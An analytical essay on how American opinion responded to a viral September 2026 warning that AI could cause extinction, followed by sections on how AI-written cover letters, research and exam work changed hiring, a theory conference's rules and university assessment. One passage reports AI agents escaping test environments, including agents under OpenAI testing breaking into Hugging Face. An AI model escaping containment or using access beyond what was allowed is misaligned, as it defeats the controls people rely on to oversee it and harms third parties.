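In September 2026 a warning about AI reached much of the American public within days, and pollsters had already asked people about the danger. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). No earlier warning about AI came as close to being a public event, so polls taken before and after it should show how such an event affects people's beliefs.

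### The warnings since 2023

The first big attempt to make experts' fears public was the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its single sentence calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its introduction, the statement is "meant to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. The signatories include the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Connor Leahy, who ran another AI company, said the statement showed "it is common knowledge" that the threats are real, according to ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

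The experts' concern about extinction was probably common knowledge among those who signed the statement, since each could read the other names and knew that the others could too. The statement did much less to inform everyone else. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, more than three years after the experts signed, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

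Other insiders had given warnings in the meantime. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes the main ones.

| Date | Warning | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google to speak freely about the risk | The New York Times |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, saying safety has taken second place to "shiny products" | X, 6.1 million views |
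| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, saying "the world is in peril" | X, about 1 million views in two days |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff of AI companies ask the US government to help slow the pace of development | Open letter |
| 8 September 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | X, more than 150 million views in two days |

Coxon's colleagues backed him almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he also wrote that the risk from present models is low. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marks also explained that developers who fear extinction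 carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible rivals.

The race is a coordination problem. A company that slows down alone falls behind and changes little, but several companies could slow down together if each knew that the others would. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing for a slower pace. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly backed it, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That is roughly what one would expect if the episode had made the leaders' private doubts common knowledge among them. The evidence for this is weak, though, because OpenAI's Sam Altman had issued his own warning days before Coxon resigned, and Axios described the companies as still going at full speed.

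Politicians from both parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used the occasion to promote a bill on oversight of advanced models, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and soon afterwards called the fears a hoax.

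The view count overstates how many people saw the post, since X counts repeat views by the same person, and many X users live outside the United States. But anyone who read the post could also see the counter, and newspapers and television repeated it. Forlini, who covers AI, got a message about the "impending AI apocalypse" from an arts reporter in a group chat whose other members don't cover technology. People who heard the warning had good reason to think their friends had heard it too, which makes Coxon's post more like Bob Dole's television commercials than his phone calls.

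### Four questions about extinction

On 16 September newspapers reported that 63% of Americans saw a risk of AI destroying humanity, according to a poll that the London firm Public First ran for POLITICO (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Two weeks later Quinnipiac University published a poll that included a question on human survival. Two polls from before the warning covered similar topics: a Yahoo News survey by YouGov (described by SmarterArticles) and a poll by the magazine The Argument (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

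| Poll | Dates | People | What they rated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
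| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned they are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

We can't conclude from the last column that fear jumped in September, because the polls' questions differ too much to compare. The two earlier polls are 26 points apart, and nothing happened between them that could have halved the fear of extinction. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe can truthfully say that the risk is moderate, that she is very concerned, and that extinction isn't likely.

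The 63% also depends on which answers the headline writers counted. In the Public First poll, 17% said destruction was almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Counting only the first two groups gives 37%, which is 16 points below the October 2025 result instead of 10 points above it. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Comparing the 63% with that figure would suggest that opinion had not changed in three years, but this comparison is no better than the others.

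Questions about the pace of AI have the same problem. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Fox News poll from January 2026, and Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) gives a Public First result from April. YouGov (2026) asked about pace for The Economist in May. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll that came after the warning.

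| Pollster | When | AI is developing too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 2026 | 59% |
| Public First | April 2026 | 44% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 71% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026 | 64% |

Majorities already thought AI was moving too fast in two of the three earlier polls, so AP-NORC's 64% can't show whether the warning made any difference. The last two rows don't suggest that it reassured people.

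### Questions that pollsters repeated

Quinnipiac asked Americans three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share who said more harm was 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025), 55% in March 2026, and 53% that September, after the warning. The rise came before Coxon resigned. The March poll surveyed 1,397 people. If the September sample was of similar size, chance alone could move the difference between the two polls by nearly four points in either direction, so a small rise after the warning is possible but a large one is not.

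This is evidence against the idea that events in September made Americans more hostile to AI in general. It doesn't prove that the warning failed, because people might become terrified of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The two polls were three years apart, so most of the rise among liberals could have come well before September. YouGov (2025) had already found growing concern about extinction between March and the middle of 2025.

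The best evidence that opinion shifted in September is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll conducted for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. In it, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain in the week of the warning. These results are consistent with a real increase in concern, but the increase may have begun before Coxon's post, and there was no comparison group of Americans who had missed the news.

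The parties are also moving in opposite directions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. That reversal came before the warning and before Trump called the fears a hoax. If it continues, AI may come to divide the parties as climate change does. For now, they differ much less on what to do, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the same survey wanting strict regulation.

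Support for slowing AI down was also high before September. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach over rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down, a total of 77%. Data for Progress, a polling firm, published a survey on 9 September in which 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It must have done most of its interviews before Coxon's post on 8 September. A few days after the post, Public First found only 48% in favour of a pause and 31% for carrying on. The most likely reason for the difference is that Public First reminded people of AI's benefits, while Data for Progress described a bill with safety rules in it.

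People may also have understood the warning differently from how Coxon meant it. He was writing about AI that its makers can't control, but when Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that in mid-September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development, not stop it.

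### Why this warning spread, and how long its effect should last

One explanation is that Americans were already angry about AI for other reasons. Lichtenberg cites three polling series in which opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In both Gallup's and YouGov's polling, at least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby, which made data centres less popular than nuclear power stations. Fear for jobs had also grown, with 79% in Gallup (2026) expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs, up from 73%.

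If discontent is the cause, the change should last as long as high electricity bills and the threat of layoffs do. It should also be a steady climb with no spike in September, which is what Quinnipiac's repeated question shows. But discontent can't explain why people shared this warning and ignored the others. Sharma resigned in the month opinion on data centres began to turn, and the 1,100 staff signed their letter months after it had turned, yet both had far smaller audiences than Coxon.

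Perhaps the source made the difference. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, so he couldn't profit from promoting its technology, and a senior colleague who still worked there agreed with him within a day. But Hinton was far more eminent, and the July letter's signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but I think that's wrong. Leike complained about priorities inside one company, while Coxon told readers that they might all be dead in four years, which is much easier to repeat to a friend.

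If people changed their minds because they trusted Coxon, the change should last until something discredits him, and it should be largest among people who think he means what he says. Public First asked whether AI leaders, rather than Coxon, were sincere. About half of Americans thought leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. More than three years after the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement meant to make their concern common knowledge, about half the public still wasn't convinced that they were concerned.

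Much of the effect may have come from repetition. Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, describe an "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more people repeat it. Critics such as the journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that Coxon offered no proof of specific wrongdoing, which suggests that most readers were responding to a claim they kept hearing, not to new evidence. Such an effect should fade within weeks or months after news coverage moves on, unless new incidents or politicians keep the claim in circulation.

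The information cascade is a related idea, but it requires people to reason well. Suppose each person has private evidence about whether AI is dangerous, this evidence is right two times in three, and people announce their views one at a time.

1. The first person goes by her own evidence.
2. If the second person's evidence agrees, he announces the same view. If it doesn't, the evidence is balanced, and we can suppose that he goes by his own.
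3. Once two people in a row have agreed, the third should join them whatever his own evidence is, because two signals outweigh one.
4. Everybody after him is in the same position, so nobody's announcement adds any information.

A million people can end up repeating a view that rests on the evidence of two. The chance that the first two agree and are right is 4/9, the chance that they agree and are wrong is 1/9, and if they disagree the process starts again. So the crowd settles on the wrong answer with probability

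(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

Such a crowd can easily be persuaded to change its mind. The two signals made the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the crowd's view. If someone who is right nine times in ten publicly disagrees, the odds become 4 to 9. Even a person whose own evidence supports the crowd would then put the odds at 8 to 9 and should switch. If concern is an information cascade, it should last until someone people trust contradicts it, and then collapse quickly.

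Trump contradicted the warning within three days, and Public First then found that 60% of Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. That isn't much of a collapse. However, some Trump voters may not have heard what he said, and others may not think he knows much about AI. The cascade model also assumes that people see one another's conclusions but not their reasons. Hubinger and Marks work on these systems and presumably weren't copying anybody, so the model fits the people who shared the post better than it fits the researchers who endorsed it.

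Gizmodo reports that Coxon attributes the reaction to timing, because AI agents had recently been escaping from their test environments. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini thinks this gave people a concrete example of AI going rogue. If so, part of the change in opinion was a sensible response to evidence and should outlast the news coverage.

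These explanations could all be partly right, and one viral post among five warnings is too little evidence to tell them apart. Measuring how long the concern lasted would help, but pollsters would have to repeat the same question. Two October polls asked related questions. AP-NORC published its results on pace a month after the warning, along with the finding that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ipsos asked 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October whether AI is good or bad for society, and 17% said "extremely bad" while 2% said "extremely good" (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). No September poll asked either question in the same words, so the results show that Americans were still uneasy in October but not whether they were any less uneasy than in September.

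Public First could test these explanations cheaply by repeating its poll. The first poll's margin of error was 2.2 points, so a second of the same size and wording would detect a fall of a little over three points from 63%. A sharp fall soon after news coverage faded would favour a cascade as the explanation, while a figure that held for a year would favour discontent or the Hugging Face break-in.

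### Whether AI became a priority

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on, and it can stay low when concern is high. In The Argument's poll from before the warning, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, about 2% did both. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of other voters (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these figures rough, but this belief seems to have made almost no difference to how people ranked AI.

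The claim in Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" seems unfair, because a voter who cares a great deal may have nobody to vote for. Few Americans think either party would handle AI better. Jain also compares AI with the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls beforehand showed that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

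No pollster seems to have published a similar ranking since September, so it's unclear whether the 6% has grown. The figures people use instead measure different things. SmarterArticles notes that AI was missing from the 16 worries in a Gallup survey of March 2026, but Gallup wrote the list, so respondents couldn't choose AI. AP-NORC's 8 in 10 comes from a survey in which people rated each goal separately. About as many gave protecting workers the same rating, and most gave it to the environment and the economy too.

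Congress offers some evidence, though only of what politicians care about. Senator Bernie Sanders announced his proposed ban on superintelligent AI on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September, and it had not become law by December. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already working on a bipartisan safety bill when, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), the warning "jolted awake" lawmakers. Congressional sources considered the bipartisan bill the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The warning seems to have drawn attention to bills that were already in progress.

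Data centres were the prominent AI issue in the midterm campaign. Common Dreams describes opposition to them as dominating the election season, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict new ones over the summer. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Unlike people who fear extinction, those who object to a data centre have a specific site to oppose and a scheduled planning meeting, where officials can reject the project and residents learn how many of their neighbours agree with them.

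SmarterArticles claims that "nothing happened" after the September warning, but its most exact measure is a London march for AI safety that drew about 300 people in February, more than six months before Coxon resigned. Some candidates did take up the warning. William Lawrence, who had won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August partly by campaigning against data centres, posted a video two days after the resignation calling for a pause on building both AI models and data centres. Voters who came to him about their electricity bills therefore heard about rogue AI as well.

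## When habits and rules change: hiring, education and publishing

Being wrong about AI has few consequences for a voter, but it can lead an employer to hire the wrong person or a lecturer to give full marks to work written by a chatbot. The habits and rules of employers and lecturers show which beliefs people act on, particularly where one side's best choice depends on what the other side knows.

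### What a cover letter is for

Employers learn something about an applicant from a good cover letter because writing one takes effort, and more effort for some applicants than for others. Economists call this signalling, and their models of it go back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence.

Suppose ten people apply for a job that each of them values at $500. Five are careful workers and five are careless, and the employer wants a careful one but can't tell them apart. Writing a letter that fits the job takes a careful applicant $20 worth of time. It would take a careless applicant $150 worth, because he would first have to work out what the job involves. The employer picks at random from the people who sent such a letter.

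A careful applicant who writes a letter has a one-in-five chance of the job, worth $100, so she writes. A careless applicant who also wrote one would have a one-in-six chance, worth about $83, so he doesn't. The employer always hires a careful worker, even if nothing in the letter is useful in itself.

Then a chatbot makes it possible for anyone to produce the letter with $1 worth of time.

| Stage | Who sends a fitting letter | What it gains the sender | Chance of hiring a careful worker |
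|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | The five careful applicants | $100 for $20 | 100% |
| The employer hasn't noticed | All ten | $50 for $1 | 50% |
| The employer ignores letters, but applicants don't know | All ten | Nothing for $1 | 50%, or more if he has other evidence |
| Applicants know that he ignores letters | Nobody | Nothing | The same |

The employer can reach the third stage without anyone else learning anything, but the last stage requires the applicants to be almost certain about what he knows. Suppose the other nine applicants are sending polished letters, and the tenth thinks there is a probability c that the employer still judges applicants by their letters. She expects to gain 50c − 1 dollars by sending one too, which is positive whenever c is above 2%. Polished letters should therefore keep arriving long after most employers have stopped caring about them.

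### Letters on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored the letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the particular job.

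Even before ChatGPT, applicants took only about a minute and a half on average to read the job post and write the letter. But workers who spent longer wrote letters with higher scores and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a letter | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 if the worker used the website's AI tool) |
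| Price cut that helped as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Did a better letter predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |

Among workers who used the website's tool, those who spent more time on their letters tended to get lower scores, so a better letter was no longer a sign of more effort.

Employers began giving less weight to application letters soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Before then, a letter three points better raised a worker's chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%. That advantage fell to about 10% after the website launched its own letter-writing tool in April 2023.

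Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the tool's launch in more detail, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and online marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The website launched the tool without warning and offered it only to workers on its more expensive plans. The researchers measured how well the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. Before the launch, employers were more likely to contact workers whose letters matched well. Afterwards, that link weakened by 52%, and the link between a good match and a job offer disappeared. The drop came in the first month and lasted until the data ended.

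Workers wrote only 17% of letters with the tool, and employers could not see which ones. The link weakened by 70% for those letters but also by 36% for the rest. Workers presumably wrote some of the rest with ChatGPT, but they must have written others themselves and got less credit for them than they would have a few months earlier.

Employers who had hired on the website before the launch cut the weight they gave to cover letters by 51%, compared with 29% for those who hadn't. Cui and colleagues suggest that the experienced employers remembered what the old applications looked like. New employers could have learned from the news, or from the many polished letters they received, since the average job drew 51 applications.

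In the experiment with Alex's emails, people judged an email as though no chatbot could have written it unless someone raised the possibility. These employers became more sceptical without anyone pointing out a particular letter, perhaps because they were comparing dozens of letters side by side and a bad choice would cost them money.

It is harder to tell what the workers knew. Their letters kept improving into 2024, when a good letter no longer helped the sender much. Perhaps workers hadn't realised this, or perhaps they had and thought one click was still worth it. They would have behaved the same way in either case, because using the tool took little time. More than three quarters of the letters written with it were sent within a minute of the click.

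### Who got the jobs

Galdin and Silbert could not observe workers' ability directly, so they estimated it with a model of the market before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without informative letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to charge more, and without informative letters they had little way to show that they were worth it.

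These results come from a simulation, and data from the real market only partly support them. The average winning bid fell nearly 5%, from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 afterwards, but applications per job also more than doubled, which could have lowered prices by itself. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, or in the share of jobs that employers filled and workers completed, in the five months after the tool's launch. The simulation could still be right about who got the jobs, because employers could have filled just as many with weaker workers.

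Employers partly replaced the letter with reputation scores, which sum up a worker's past reviews. The link between a worker's score and the chance of hearing from an employer grew 22% stronger. Reviews are harder to fake with a chatbot, but new workers have none. Galdin and Silbert also estimated that everything employers could see besides the letter, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

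### A conference that wants to see its authors

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faced a similar problem with research papers. A proof of an important result used to show that its authors understood the subject. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them.

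For the 2027 conference, the committee limited each author to five papers, stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers and decided to make all submissions public. It also required a video. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author appears on screen and explains the main ideas for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

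The video does what the cover letter used to do. Someone who understands a proof can talk about it for half an hour with little preparation, but anyone else would have to learn the subject first. The video will work as long as that difference in effort lasts. An author can already rehearse a script written by a chatbot, though she would still struggle with questions at the conference.

AI began solving some of the hardest open problems in about mid-May 2026. STOC responded in less than six months, with new rules in its call for papers that applied to papers due on 2 November. For the previous conference, authors had to leave their names off their papers, according to STOC's *General Information*. That year's AI experiment was much milder. Authors could use a tool based on Google's Gemini to look for mistakes before they submitted, according to STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback*.

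How the committee adopted the rules matters as much as how quickly it did. Its 99 members argued about them intensely and then voted, so each member could see how many of the others took the problem seriously. That is close to common knowledge for a group of that size, although it doesn't extend to the authors.

STOC received 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the two years before. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more if it didn't introduce new rules, so it's unclear from the total whether the rules discouraged anyone. Other conferences are also growing quickly. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

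### Exams

At Brown University, the economist Roberto Serrano let students in an advanced mathematical economics class take their exams at home in spring 2026, after a deadly shooting on campus the previous December. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that the midterm average was 96, compared with averages from the 60s to the 80s in earlier years. ChatGPT and many of the students gave an oddly convoluted answer to one question.

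*Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (Austin, 2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article, gives the rest of the story. Serrano emailed the class to say that the final would be in person and that he would void the midterm if the results didn't roughly match. Of the 86 students, 18 dropped the course and nine more missed the final. Those 27 included 22 of the 40 students who had scored 100 on the midterm. The students who took the final averaged 48.

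Some of the drop could have come from a harder exam or a weaker class, but neither explains why more than half of the students with perfect scores never took the final. Serrano had probably guessed what was going on before he emailed the students. His email let them all know at once that he had guessed.

One class is weak evidence of how common AI cheating is. *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It* (Kumar, 2026) cites a study that put the rate at 9%, but the researchers collected their data in spring 2024, when chatbots were much weaker.

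Many institutions changed their exams only in 2026. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) reports that Princeton is bringing back supervisors at in-person exams after 133 years. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) describes how some business schools have revived oral defences, in which students answer questions about their work. The University of Glasgow's *GenAI for Assessment Guidance in Academic Year 2026-27* bans generative AI from supervised assessments unless the instructions allow it, and has separate rules for unsupervised ones.

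On 11 November the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, published research titled *Making AI work for students* (2026). The regulator expects universities to make their assessments "secure", which in many cases will mean testing students without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). A week later Ofqual, England's assessment regulator, wrote to exam boards about AI in coursework (*Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments*, 2026). Its head, Ian Bauckham, had already promised "far, far more scrutiny" of plans for written coursework in new qualifications, according to Dyson's *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (2026).

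Money is one reason for the delay. *The perfect storm*, a report on British higher education, says that the kinds of assessment universities are turning to can be among the most expensive, at a time when budgets are shrinking. Competition for students may be another. Serrano's course normally had no more than 30 students, but it had 86 in the term when he announced take-home exams. A lecturer who brings back supervised exams while colleagues keep theirs at home can expect fewer students. Lecturers might therefore prefer that everyone switched, but still not want to go first.

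A familiar voice on the phone also used to be evidence of who was calling, because it was hard for anyone else to produce. A bank can decide on its own to replace voice checks with something harder to copy, but relatives have to agree on a code word. Advice to choose a code word is evidence that the advisers know about the risk, but it doesn't show how many families have chosen one.

### Where people carry on as before

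Other habits have changed much less. In the Washington AI Network's poll in late May 2026, 16% of Americans said they trusted AI "a lot" to give accurate information, yet over a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere. About a fifth had asked a chatbot about money or taxes that week, and about a fifth had asked one a legal question. Seven in ten were concerned about AI deepfakes in the midterm elections, and 44% expected to use a chatbot to fact-check a candidate, so at least 14% were in both groups.

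Not checking an AI's answer can be sensible. Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong and acting on a wrong one costs $20. The expected loss from not checking is $1, while five minutes of checking costs $1.25 for someone who values her time at $15 an hour. If a mistake about a medicine would cost her $2,000, the expected loss is $100 and she should certainly check.

About a third of heavy users said they always check answers, a larger share than among the public. But heavy users were also more likely to have acted on an unchecked answer that week, partly because they ask more questions and so have more chances to skip a check.

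People seldom find out when an AI's answer was wrong, whereas an employer who picks a poor programmer finds out within days. This is a better explanation for why people don't check answers than a lack of common knowledge, which can't explain it because a person can check an answer whatever anyone else knows or does.

Universities have also been slow to act on what they know. In August 2026, three quarters of British universities still set remote exams without supervision, according to The Spectator Australia's opinion piece *Universities must urgently crack down on AI exam cheating* (2026). Supervision doesn't always help. One of Kumar's students, sitting at the back of a lecture hall, watched many others consult ChatGPT on their phones during an in-class assessment for a course that also sets take-home exams.

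### Who changes first

The cases only partly support the idea that small groups, whose members deal with one another repeatedly and have money at stake, reach shared knowledge sooner than whole populations.

| Who | When AI could do it | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers on Freelancer.com | November 2022 (ChatGPT), April 2023 (the website's tool) | Gave letters about half the weight by mid-May 2023 | Under six months |
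| STOC's committee | About mid-May 2026 | Rules in force by 2 November 2026 | Under six months |
| Princeton | November 2022 | Exam supervisors back by September 2026 | 46 months |
| England's university regulator | November 2022 | Guidance on 11 November 2026 | 47 months |
| American adults | November 2022 | 15% always checked AI answers in May 2026 | 42 months so far |

The starting dates are debatable. ChatGPT could write a passable essay in 2022, but a mathematics department could reasonably count from July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. That would cut Princeton's lag to 14 months, still more than twice the employers' lag.

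Freelancer.com's employers adapted faster than universities, and group size and repeated contact don't seem to explain why. The site has thousands of employers, and in more than 99.9% of applications the worker had never worked for that employer. University departments are small, and lecturers see the same colleagues and students for years, yet they were slow to adapt. The employers had money at stake, got quick feedback and didn't need anyone's agreement. The knowledge they gained so quickly was also private, since each could ignore application letters without knowing whether other employers did.

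The STOC committee is the only group in the table that clearly reached shared knowledge. It is small, its members know one another's field, and it had a deadline. One good case is weak support for the idea. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because newspapers write about universities that bring back exams and not about those that never dropped them. A fairer test would compare lecturers who choose their own exams with lecturers in the same subject and year whose departments choose for them.

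### Rules from a single authority

A rule can change without shared knowledge if one authority has the power to impose it. The Office for Students can penalise universities whose assessments fall short, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). A university could bring back exam halls to avoid a penalty while half its lecturers still thought they could spot an AI essay, so the new rule would be evidence only of what a few officials believed.

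But officials' rules have little effect when the people they apply to don't follow them. In August 2026 the think tank Policy Exchange argued that unsupervised online exams already broke existing requirements, according to MLex's *UK universities need stronger exam regulation to keep pace with AI* (2026). If that is right, most British universities were breaking the rules and kept doing so. *The perfect storm* likewise describes a gap between universities' policies and what staff and students experience day to day.

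An authority can also create the missing shared knowledge. When a regulator publishes its expectations, every university knows that its competitors have received them too, so a university that brings back exams has less reason to fear going first. Like the head teacher's demonstration in the school hall, the announcement works more by making information public than by giving an order.

People in universities have publicly disputed the regulator's advice. Kelly Coate, the provost of a private university in London, called a return to in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do in response to AI (*Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argued that universities could protect their standards without giving up coursework. They disagree with the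 regulator about the remedy. Like a politician's dismissal of a video as AI, this argument makes sense only if both sides expect their readers to know what the software can do.

Authority can't explain a rule when the people it applies to ask for it. In November 2026, Stanford students demanded in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating, according to The College Fix's *Stanford students demand in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating* (2026). A student has little reason to ask for a supervised quiz unless she thinks that many of her classmates are using AI and won't stop on their own. She may be wrong about how many, but she is acting on a belief about other people, and when she asks in public, classmates who agree with her learn that they aren't alone.
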